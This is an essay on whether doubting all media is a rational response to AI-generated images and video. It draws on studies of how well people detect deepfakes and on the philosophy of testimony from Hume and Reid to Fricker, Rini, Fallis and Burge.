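# Whether Blanket Skepticism Is a Rational Response to Synthetic Media

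## What "trust nothing" advice says and how to judge it

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has produced or substantially altered, with or without intent to deceive. Many now pass for real recordings, and technologists, academics and columnists often tell the public to stop believing what it sees online. In its strongest form, this advice is blanket skepticism, which means doubting all media and all reports equally, whatever their source or content. Whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate depends on how common fakes are, how well people can spot them and what people lose when they stop believing genuine reports.

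Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much-quoted version of this advice at the end of 2025, in a 20-page slideshow about AI and his platform. The technology news site TechSpot quotes him as expecting people to move from assuming that what they see is real to "starting with skepticism." He continues, "Paying attention to who is sharing something and why." BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting 'real media' rather than AI content* includes extracts in which he also calls for platforms to show where an account is, how old it is and what else it has posted. He expects the shift to skepticism to be uncomfortable. According to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*, he cites the writer Malcolm Gladwell's argument that people believe by default because the benefits of easy communication and cooperation far outweigh the occasional harm of falling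 for a lie.

The remark about sources changes the advice a good deal. A reader who trusts a familiar photojournalist more than a week-old account is not strictly a blanket skeptic, who would doubt both equally.

### Three kinds of blanket skepticism

People who recommend trusting nothing may mean any of the following:

- Disbelieve every item, that is, conclude that it is fake.
- Suspend judgment on every item, and hold no view on whether it is genuine.
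- Believe nothing until someone independent of the source has confirmed it.

An article in The Blaze, a US news outlet, comes close to recommending universal disbelief. It tells readers to assume that "nothing on the internet is real," including animal videos on Facebook. Disbelieving a clip means believing it is fake, and that belief is wrong whenever the clip is genuine.

Suspending judgment avoids that mistake but leaves a person with no view on anything. People seem to find it hard. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers labeled about 16,000 AI-generated videos as "real," "generated" or "uncertain." They chose "uncertain" in only 5.8% of their judgments and wrongly called the video real in 33.9%. Being asked to sort the videos may have pushed them to choose "real" or "generated."

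A post on the NeuroLogica blog, *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026), recommends withholding judgment on a picture or video until someone has verified it. The post suggests that a minute or two is enough for most items, and warns readers against concluding that everything is fake.

Most common advice seems to mean this last policy, though it is often worded more like a call for disbelief. In *Too good to be true*, an article from Macquarie University in Australia, Diaz (2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Dali Kaafar as suggesting that people assume posts are AI-generated unless they know otherwise. A reader who followed this paraphrase literally would reject every genuine post that nobody had vouched for. Kaafar's own words are milder. He says people should now treat a post as something that "may be fake unless there is a reason to trust it," and he recommends looking at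 the history of the account behind it. A reader could follow that advice and still believe a good deal.

Waiting for confirmation also turns into suspending judgment when there is too much to check. Someone who scrolls past 200 clips in an evening will verify two or three and hold no view on the rest. Detection software doesn't help much. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, ran 18 detection programs on 10,000 videos that they had compressed the way social media platforms do. No program caught more than 15% of the fakes at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the real videos.

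### How well people spot synthetic video

Nobody would need a general policy of doubt if people could spot fakes by looking. The hardest cases for public life are deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that appears to record a real person doing or saying something they did not. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, distinguish deepfakes from recorded video and from video that has only been distorted, for example with an echo or a ghosting filter. "Synthetic" also doesn't mean "false," since an AI-made diagram can be accurate, and genuine footage of a flood can mislead if its caption names the wrong country.

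The most careful recent measurement of how well people tell AI video from recorded video comes from Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*. In November 2025 they showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Each person saw nine recorded clips and nine clips from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and never saw two versions of the same topic. Participants labeled 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about equally well on recorded clips (63.5%) and AI clips (61.5%).

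A score like this depends on both discernment and response bias. Discernment is how well a person tells genuine items from fake ones. Psychologists often report it as d', which is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. Xue and colleagues found an average d' of 0.66, which is low. Response bias is a general leaning toward one answer whatever the item is. Psychologists write it as c, and here it was close to zero, meaning the group did not favor "AI" or "human-made."

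Groups with similar overall scores can have very different response biases. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested muted five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, recognized 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. With equal numbers of each, that comes to about 64% correct, close to the result of Xue and colleagues. But most of the students' mistakes were accepting fakes as real. They saw these clips mixed with fakes from two other collections, which they found easier to spot, and the contrast may have made the newer fakes look genuine.

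Averages also hide large differences between generators. The students caught about three quarters of the clips from two commercial systems, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from the opening frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were barely more likely to flag these LTX clips than real footage.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar spread when 87 people judged 36 silent clips. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it was 79% for clips that AI had animated from a still image and 43% for clips it had made from a text description alone. Participants called about 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips "AI." Fewer than half of all their answers were therefore "AI," which does not support the general bias toward assuming clips are synthetic that the researchers describe. That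 bias does appear for real footage of natural scenery, which participants misjudged slightly more than half the time.

People do better when they can hear a clip and know the speaker, although the fakes in such tests tend to be older types. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, collected deepfakes of public figures from sites such as YouTube, most of them face swaps or altered lip movements. Their 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, recognized 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. But hearing a voice does not guarantee that people will spot a fake. *Factors Influencing Individuals' Intentions to Misuse LLM-Based Generative AI* summarizes earlier research in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

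*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which accuracy on deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89%, but those videos came from earlier generators, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. None of these experiments matches ordinary viewing very well, since participants knew they were supposed to look for fakes.

How confident people are matters as well as how often they are right. People are well calibrated when the two match, so that they are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. Chen and Goh's participants were less accurate on deepfakes than on real videos but equally confident about both, so their calibration was worse on the deepfakes. The participants in the study by Xue and colleagues seem well calibrated on average, with 63.7% confidence and 62.5% accuracy. But the lowest-scoring quarter were overconfident, with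 62% confidence and 45% accuracy, while the top quarter were underconfident, with 67% confidence and 82% accuracy. Some of the gap between their scores is luck, because each participant saw only 18 clips. Chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14.

### A video of a minister taking a bribe

Suppose a reader sees a 20-second clip, posted by an unknown account, of a government minister accepting an envelope of cash. The caption names the contractor handing it over. Examining the clip more closely will not help much, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the account.

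Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, which covers anything a person or institution tells others, in speech, in writing or in a captioned recording. Here, whoever runs the account is telling the reader that the minister took the money. Philosophers hold two main views on when a hearer may believe testimony.

According to reductionism, the reader needs positive reasons before believing a claim, and those reasons must not rest on bare trust. Having seen the account's earlier claims turn out to be true would help. A newspaper's confirmation would help too, but only if the reader has grounds for relying on the newspaper.

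Anti-reductionists hold that the reader may believe the clip without reasons to trust it, unless there is reason to doubt it. They call information that removes the justification for a belief a defeater. Travel records placing the minister abroad that day would be a defeater because they would show that the claim is false. Learning that the same account posted a fabricated clip last month would also be a defeater because it would show that the source is unreliable, though the minister may still have taken the money.

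Much of the dispute about blanket skepticism is about whether the general fact that anyone can now fake a video counts as a defeater (a reason to withhold belief that would otherwise be justified). If it does, even an anti-reductionist, who thinks we may believe testimony by default, should stop believing unfamiliar videos, and reductionism and anti-reductionism recommend much the same thing. If a defeater has to concern the particular clip or account, the reader may go on believing most of what they see.

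One kind of skeptic concludes that the clip is fake, which helps a guilty minister (researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend). Another forms no view. A third waits for confirmation and looks for a second recording, a reporter who has spoken to the contractor, or a bank record. None of them has yet learned whether the minister is honest, because even proof that the clip is fake would not show that the minister never took a bribe.

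### What a suspicious look is worth

If the clip looks fake to the reader, how much that should count depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of items in a given stream that are fake. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up with fake items than with genuine ones.

The figures from Shykula and colleagues give a rough likelihood ratio for a viewer's impression that a clip is fake. Their students said "fake" to 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips, so that verdict was about 2.2 times as common for fakes. If one clip in ten is fake, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.2 brings them to about 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the clip is fake, so a clip that looks fake is still probably real. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to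 CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If half the clips are fake, the same impression raises the chance to 69%. For the LTX clips, the ratio is barely above 1, so a viewer's impression changes the odds very little at any base rate.

A reader who rejects everything labels 100% of fakes and 100% of genuine clips "fake," so the ratio of the two rates is exactly 1. Because the verdict is the same for every clip, it carries no information about whether a particular clip is genuine.

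A reader who trusts nothing can still get a respectable score. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips, 12 of them fake. Participants were right 54.7% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students. Someone who called every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. In the full collection, where about 70% of the videos are fake, the same policy would score about 70%, which none of the 18 detection programs beat. One program, FIRE, flagged every video as fake at its standard setting, including the real ones, so it would get a perfect score on a measure that counted only the fakes avoided.

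### The yardstick

A fair test of advice about what to believe is whether it moves people's beliefs closer to the truth, counting both the false beliefs they gain and the true beliefs they lose. Confidence counts too, so a reader who goes from 50% to 80% sure of something true has improved.

The table applies this test to an invented stream of 100 clips, 10 of them fake. It covers only beliefs about whether each clip is genuine.

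| Policy | True beliefs | False beliefs | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every clip | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Disbelieve every clip | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Suspend judgment on every clip | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for confirmation, with time to check 5 clips correctly | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Universal disbelief does worst with these numbers, though it would do best if 90 of the clips were fake. Suspending judgment produces no errors at any base rate, but the reader never finds out about the minister. To choose between suspending judgment and believing everything, a reader has to decide how many truths they would miss to avoid one falsehood, and the answer might reasonably differ between a bribery scandal and a video of hens on a trampoline.

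The yardstick applies to beliefs, and actions can call for more caution. If a relative calls in trouble and asks for money at once, it is sensible to call them back before sending any, even if the voice is very probably real, because the check takes a minute and the loss could be large.

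## The case for doubting by default

Few philosophers since the ancient skeptics have recommended doubting everything that other people say. Most theorists accept that testimony can justify belief, as Rini notes in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) calls it "all but universally agreed" that people can sometimes gain knowledge from testimony. The nearest thing to blanket skepticism that he cites is the philosopher Sven Bernecker's "news abstinence", but this response to fake news is selective, since it involves consuming less news and avoiding certain sources and topics.

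A defense of doubt by default has to draw on writers who don't go that far themselves. Some hold that a hearer needs evidence before believing a report, and others argue that deepfakes have weakened the evidence hearers used to have. If both are right, someone who sees an unfamiliar clip will often lack enough evidence to believe it, and should withhold belief.

### Hume and Clifford on evidence

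In the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. How far we should trust a particular report depends on how regularly reports of its kind have done so. Hume thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character or stand to gain from what they say.

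The hearer then has to weigh the report against the improbability of the event. Hume's example is an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, although the accounts were true. But he also thought enough good testimony could establish a very strange event. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, he would have believed them.

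Under Hume's rule, the reader has little reason to believe the bribery clip from an unknown account. The reader has no experience of how often the account gets things right, and its owner may well gain from a scandal. Under the same rule, the reader could believe a newspaper with a good record if the story wasn't too unlikely.

The English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always morally wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held the man responsible for their deaths, however sincerely he believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. He thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had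 arrived safely. Clifford also worried that people who believe carelessly lose the habit of testing what they hear and make it easier for others to deceive them.

Clifford's rule is one of the strictest in the philosophy of belief, and someone who shares the bribery clip without a second thought plainly breaks it. But Clifford said in the same essay that the rule would not turn people into universal skeptics. He allowed belief in another person's statement when there are reasonable grounds for thinking that the person knows the matter and is telling the truth. The American philosopher William James objected in 1896 that belief aims at finding truth as well as avoiding error, so a person who avoids every error by believing nothing has still done badly.

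### Fricker's case against gullibility

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) makes the best-known modern argument for requiring reasons before trusting what someone says. She rejects anti-reductionism, the view that we may trust speakers by default unless we have reason not to. Philosophers from Thomas Reid in the 18th century to C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in the 20th have defended versions of this view, which Fricker calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating." She argues that any competent speaker of a language knows too much about how assertions can turn out false to want to trust everyone by default.

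One argument for anti-reductionism is that people often gain knowledge from testimony but generally can't confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker accepts the first premise but denies the second. Her reply distinguishes two things a reductionist might try to show.

Global reductionism is the attempt to show that testimony in general is reliable, using only evidence that doesn't depend on testimony. Fricker considers this hopeless, because children acquire their language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting the people around them. An adult who set aside everything that rests on testimony would have very little left to check it with. She would be much like the man in a thought experiment by Barry Stroud, which appears in Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. The man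 wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and seems unable to know whether the pictures match anything outside.

Local reductionism requires much less. The hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement, and she may draw on everything else she knows, including things she learned from other people. A record of accurate reports is one such ground, but Fricker points out that someone notorious for getting things wrong can still be right about what they had for breakfast, and that a generally reliable person becomes less reliable on a subject that upsets them. Fricker therefore wants hearers to monitor speakers, which means assessing each speaker's trustworthiness instead of assuming it.

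For Fricker, grounds for trust have to concern the speaker. Suppose an account posts a clip as evidence that a minister took money. A reader who already knows about the money from bank records can infer that the account told the truth, but learns nothing new from it. A reader with no such records and no history for the account should not, on Fricker's view, believe the clip. The same reader could believe a correspondent who has reported accurately on that ministry for ten years. Fricker would have readers doubt strangers by default on contested matters, but a speaker's track record gives them a practical way to overcome that doubt.

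Michaelian, in *In defence of gullibility* (2010), accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need reasons to trust a speaker. But he draws on lie-detection research to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly, so monitoring cannot supply those reasons. Together, these two claims make a much stronger case for doubt than Fricker's alone, and people's poor scores at spotting synthetic clips strengthen it further. If viewers need evidence of trustworthiness, and neither the speaker's manner nor the look of the footage provides much, they will not have enough evidence to trust most clips from strangers.

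Michaelian is only moderately pessimistic, because he finds some hope in research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory. They tend to do so afterward, from a third party or physical evidence, and rarely from the liar's face. A viewer of the bribery clip can likewise wait to see whether anyone finds the payment.

Fricker also distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only raise the question, which bears on whether the mere existence of deepfakes counts as a defeater. On the stronger version of the right to trust, only strong evidence of untrustworthiness cancels the right, and the fact that anyone can fake a video falls well short of that. On the weaker version, anything that makes a speaker's trustworthiness doubtful is enough. An anti-reductionist who accepts the weaker version should therefore look further before believing scandalous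 clips from unknown accounts, though some clips will pass.

### Rini's backstop argument

Fricker's reader can still rely on people she has reason to trust. Rini argues in four steps that deepfakes could also weaken trust in ordinary spoken and written reports.

1. Trusting what people say is reasonable partly because liars and careless speakers risk their reputations.
2. Recordings raise that risk, both by exposing false statements afterward and by discouraging people from making them in the first place.
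3. Once convincing deepfakes are common, people can dismiss any recording as fake, so recordings settle fewer disputes and frighten fewer liars.
4. Speakers then have less reason to be honest and careful, and hearers have less reason to trust them.

Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they play the two roles described in the second step. The more familiar role is exposure after the fact, or "acute correction." Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. He resigned within weeks. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, she released a recording from her phone, and he soon had to resign.

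She thinks the deterrent effect, or "passive regulation," matters more. Anyone describing a public event knows that a recording might exist, which gives even people who don't value honesty a reason to be accurate. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey gave a damaging account of their conversations, and Trump hinted that he might have tapes. No tapes appeared. Many observers then found Comey more believable, since an FBI director would surely have considered that he might have been recorded before he spoke.

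The third step depends on how recordings differ from testimony. Rini saw a 19th-century painting of a Greek temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the scene for effect. Viewers treat a painting as something like the painter's testimony, but a photograph as closer to seeing for themselves. She fears that a series of public disputes over alleged deepfakes will reduce recordings to the status of paintings, so that each is only as good as its maker's reputation. Recordings could then no longer settle disputes between people whose accounts conflict.

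An obvious objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for decades and still trust one another. Rini replies that video is more gripping than still pictures, that machine learning lets fakers produce it in bulk, and that video has been the backstop for photographs. She also thinks fakers will be able to answer challenges quickly. In 2016, a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the cameras present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed the grab. The videos were persuasive because nobody believed that someone could fake matching footage overnight. A second video of the minister and his envelope, shot from another angle, would be less persuasive now.

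It is hard to say how much this should lower anyone's trust. Rini limits the argument to testimony about public events, since few people expect a recording of what they say at home. She suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread, but she does not measure this deterrent effect, and if it was small, little will be lost. She grants that people had workable rules for trusting each other before recordings existed, though she doubts that a society used to cameras could easily return to them.

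More awkwardly, reflexive distrust of all recordings is the outcome the skeptic most wants to avoid. A politician has nothing to fear from a hidden camera if the public believes no footage. Widespread blanket skepticism would therefore do much of the damage described in the third step, even if deepfakes were rare.

### Fallis's argument from information

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, considers how much information a viewer can get from a single video, using a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. As Cavedon-Taylor explains in *Deepfakes*, a signal carries the information that something happened if the signal is more likely when it happened than when it did not. The greater the difference, the more information the signal carries. For example, red, yellow and black bands on a snake indicate that it is venomous, because coral snakes have them. If harmless king snakes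 with similar bands move into the area, the bands carry less information about whether a snake is venomous, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

Cheap deepfakes make video weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a minister is accused of taking a bribe, and a reader has a 0.9 chance of seeing a video that appears to show it if he did. Before deepfakes, the chance of seeing such a video if he didn't was 0.01, because somebody would have had to hire a lookalike or a special effects studio. The likelihood ratio was therefore 0.9/0.01, or 90. If cheap deepfakes have raised the 0.01 to 0.3, the ratio falls to 3, even if the video is genuine.

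Suppose 100 of 1,000 ministers have taken bribes, and a reader sees incriminating videos of 90 of them. Before deepfakes, the reader also sees such videos of 9 innocent ministers, so 90 of the 99 ministers on video are guilty. With deepfakes, the number of innocent ministers on video rises to 270, so only 90 of 360 are guilty. The next table repeats the calculation for ministers the reader had stronger or weaker reason to suspect.

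| Chance of guilt before seeing the video | After seeing it, ratio of 90 | After seeing it, ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 3% |
| 10% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |

In the middle row, the minister is probably innocent despite a video that would once have come close to proving guilt. A reader who still treated such videos as near-proof would often be wrong.

But a ratio of 3 is still evidence, and it should raise the middle-row reader's suspicion of the minister from 10% to 25%. A blanket skeptic who ignores the video stays at 10%, which treats the ratio as 1. A skeptic who drops below 10% because they take the video as a sign of a smear campaign makes a bigger mistake. Weak evidence can also accumulate. Four independent items with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81, nearly as good as the old video on its own. Four clips from the same faker would not be independent,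 but a clip, a bank record and a contractor's confession are much more likely to be.

The figure of 0.3 is also very high. It means the reader would see convincing bribery videos of three in every ten innocent ministers. Fakers might manage that during a bitter election, but nobody has a reason to fake most kinds of video that often. Harris makes a similar point by comparing a video of a politician uttering a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. The two are equally easy to fake, but fakes weaken the first much more as evidence. He adds that only relevant and convincing fakes matter. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and he saw little reason for them to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician's speech. Fallis's argument therefore supports doubting scandalous clips of well-known people much more than it supports doubting a cousin's wedding video.

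Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but deny that the threat is serious. They draw a comparison with animal signals, which stay reliable despite mimics because faking them is often difficult or burdensome, or because other animals punish cheats. They add that a signal can be worth heeding even when most instances of it are false. A bee loses little by visiting a flower with no pollen and may lose a lot by missing a full one, so it can do better by continuing to visit even if empty flowers outnumber full ones. But if the fake flowers eat bees, a few are enough to make visiting a bad policy.

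The comparison with bees is a good answer to anyone who would ignore all video as soon as fakes became common. The claim about safeguards is less convincing now because convincing fakes are easy and cheap to make, although being caught publishing one can still ruin a news organization. Other critics, including Joshua Habgood-Coote and Sorell (2022, *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*), dispute how much of the problem comes from the technology.

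### The fake-barn argument

Some philosophers argue that a viewer who correctly believes what a genuine video shows may still not know it if they could easily have watched a fake instead. They rely on a thought experiment that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. In it, Henry is driving through countryside where, unknown to him, almost every barn is a painted front with nothing behind it. He happens to look at the one real barn and correctly thinks it is a barn. Most epistemologists say he doesn't know this, because he would have thought the same if he had looked at any of the fakes.

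In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) imagines a radiologist, Derek, who correctly concludes that a patient's scan shows no tumor. A hacker has added fake tumors to all the other scans in the batch. Derek used his skill properly, but it seems only luck that he picked the untouched scan. The case is plausible. In an experiment Matthews describes, radiologists failed to identify fake tumors 90% of the time, and still got 60% of the doctored scans wrong after the researchers had told them about the tampering.

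Philosophers often explain such cases with a safety condition. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Neither Henry's belief nor Derek's is safe. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, quote Fallis as saying that, for this sort of reason, a true belief from a genuine video "probably does not qualify as knowledge."

Matthews makes the argument more threatening by reducing the number of fakes to one. On the version of safety that Duncan Pritchard defends, a belief's safety depends on how similar the actual situation is to one in which the person goes wrong, however improbable the error. A batch with a single doctored scan, or a feed with a single excellent deepfake, is very similar to the world we already live in. It seems to follow that people know almost nothing from online video, even though nearly everything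 they believe from it is true. Harris argues that the mere likelihood that fakes exist is enough to threaten knowledge, even if there are none. Unlike Fallis's argument, which depends on how many relevant fakes a viewer is likely to meet, this one would apply even where they are very rare.

Not everyone accepts the verdict about a single fake. Matthews notes that John Greco's rival account requires an ability to reach the truth "almost always" in a given environment. Derek has that ability, and therefore knows, when one scan in the batch is doctored, but not when nearly all of them are. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) reports that people without philosophical training are more willing than epistemologists to say that the man in the barn story knows what he is looking at. An argument that rests on a judgment many people don't share is a weak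 basis for advice to the public.

Even if Pritchard is right, his conclusion is about knowledge, and Derek may still be justified in being very confident. Suppose he reads 1,000 scans, one of which is doctored. If he reads the genuine ones well and believes what he sees each time, he will be right about at least 99% of them, so that level of confidence would be well calibrated. Pritchard holds that the owner of a ticket in a huge lottery likewise doesn't know it will lose, because a world in which it wins differs from ours only by a few numbered balls. The owner should still be almost certain of losing. If Derek learned that a hacker had doctored most of the batch, he should lose his confidence too, but the reason would be the high proportion of doctored scans.

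Suspending judgment wouldn't give Derek the knowledge he lacks, because knowledge requires belief. Matthews rejects suspending judgment as a general response to online video, since people rely on video to learn about everything from historical events to wedding venues.

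## The case for trusting by default

In the version of anti-reductionism given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer has a right to believe a speaker unless she has a defeater that the rest of her evidence doesn't counter. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that she must be alert enough to notice a defeater if one turned up.

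That addition rules out much foolish trust. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a man named Quinn who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't know it, because no evidence of a lie would have changed his mind. Someone who would keep believing a clip after its maker confessed to faking it is in much the same position.

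### Reid on honesty and trust

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, gave the classic defense of default trust in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). In the chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that human nature contains two principles that fit each other, a tendency to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and a tendency to believe what other people say (the principle of credulity).

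Reid thought that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying always needs a motive. He compared truth to food, which people eat because they are hungry, and lying to medicine, which they take only for its effect. Even the greatest liars, he wrote, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie.

Reid's evidence for a natural tendency to believe is that trust declines with age. In his account, children believe everything they are told until someone deceives them, and adults learn to be suspicious. If people trusted others because experience had shown them to be reliable, small children would trust least and the most experienced adults would trust most. He added that without this natural tendency, few people could find grounds for believing even a thousandth of what they hear.

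The argument about children explains where trust comes from, but instincts can mislead. Reid trusted this one because he believed God had given people the tendencies to tell the truth and to believe others so that they could learn from one another. A reader who doesn't share his theology needs another reason to think the instinct leads to truth, and the obvious one is that people usually tell the truth. Reid relied on this himself when he said that lies weaken the authority of testimony but don't destroy it, because they are "comparatively few."

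His default therefore depends partly on how common lies are, and partly on lying taking more effort than telling the truth. That difference in effort is much smaller for someone with a video generator. One person with the right software can post a thousand invented clips in a day, while their honest remarks to neighbors won't appear in anyone's feed.

Reid and Hume differ little about particular reports. Reid thought that people learn to reject some testimony as their reason matures, and that a report can be irresistible when it comes from many honest witnesses with nothing to gain and no chance to collude. Hume listed nearly the same considerations. They disagree about what a hearer should do when she has no such evidence either way.

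### Coady on checking what people say

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody could show that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a hearer who wants to know whether people usually tell the truth. She checks what Alice says by asking Bill. She then needs a reason to trust Bill, so she asks Carly. To check Carly, she must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, whom she must also check.

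A person could try to check claims for herself, but she would soon run out of time. She can check a weather forecast by going outside and a bus timetable by waiting at the stop, but these are easy cases. Confirming them gives her little evidence about whether books are right about the battle of Waterloo or doctors are right about the safe dose of a blood pressure drug.

Coady's argument is a problem for the most sensible kind of blanket skeptic, who believes nothing until someone independent has confirmed it. For the clip of the minister taking an envelope, confirmation will probably come from a newspaper, a fact-checking site or the contractor. If the skeptic applies her rule to them too, each confirmation needs another. If she exempts them, she is trusting some sources without confirmation, and her skepticism is no longer blanket.

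The argument is weaker against Fricker, who agrees that checking testimony as a whole is hopeless and asks only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Anti-reductionists answer her with cases where such reasons seem to be missing. A three-year-old learns from her parents without assessing their track record. A traveler in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the traveler's situation gives her reasons even though she knows nothing about the stranger. For example, few people have anything to gain by sending a tourist the wrong way.

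Kenyon's reply is plausible, and it brings the two camps closer. If ordinary circumstances supply enough reasons, a reductionist can believe most of what an anti-reductionist believes. The circumstances of the bribery clip are less reassuring, because many people may gain from a minister's disgrace.

### What consistent doubt would remove

Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most reductionists and anti-reductionists consider testimony an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as we think we do. He quotes Hume, who is usually associated with reductionism, as calling reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life."

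A person who doubted all reports equally would no longer know her own date of birth, because she learned it from her parents and a certificate. She would have no view on what is in her pills, whether Mongolia exists or who won the last election. She would keep what she had seen, remembered or worked out for herself, but she would understand less of it. If she watched a video of a minister taking a bribe, she would see one man hand another an envelope, but she would not know that one of them was a minister, that his department awards contracts or that the law forbids such payments, because she learned all of this from other people.

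Suppose an ordinary adult has 10,000 beliefs that rest on what others have said, and that 500 of them are false. Giving up all 10,000 would remove the 500 false beliefs but also the 9,500 true ones. These figures are invented, and the real share of false beliefs may be higher, but it would have to be very high before giving up all 10,000 seemed worthwhile.

This shows that people can live by blanket skepticism only if they make it selective, and its defenders then need to explain which reports they exempt from doubt. It doesn't show that anyone should believe the clip, since a person can trust her birth certificate and still doubt what an unknown account posts.

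### Burge on intelligible speech

The American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show that default trust has a basis in reason itself. His Acceptance Principle, from the 1993 paper "Content Preservation," holds that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that she understands, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) sets out the argument in three steps.

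1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because expressing a thought requires beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has reliable perception, memory and reasoning, and corrects its mistakes.
3. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, although other evidence can outweigh it.

Rational people also lie when it suits them, which seems to undermine the second step. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. A liar may be acting sensibly, but his reason is failing in that function. Burge thinks the hearer may presume that a speaker has no special motive to lie unless there is some sign of one.

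Graham is willing to grant the Acceptance Principle but doubts this argument for it, because something can have a function and usually fail to perform it. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, but almost none do. A rabbit's sense of danger may send it running from harmless noises more often than from foxes and still keep it alive. So even if the function of reason is to present truth, reasoning beings may not do so most of the time. If Graham is right, default trust depends on how truthful people actually are, as it does in Reid's argument without God.

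On Burge's account, a person can be entitled to a belief without being able to say why, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains. The entitlement comes from using an ability that is reliable in normal conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that the belief is accurate. Graham takes the normal conditions for understanding speech to be those in which the ability developed, both over human evolution and in each person's childhood, and neither of these included video generators.

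A person who leaves normal conditions without realizing it keeps her entitlement. Someone who comes across a feed full of fabricated posts, with no reason to suspect them, may therefore be entitled to many false beliefs. This would not trouble Burge, who never thought entitlement guaranteed truth. But it means a person can satisfy the Acceptance Principle and still have very inaccurate beliefs.

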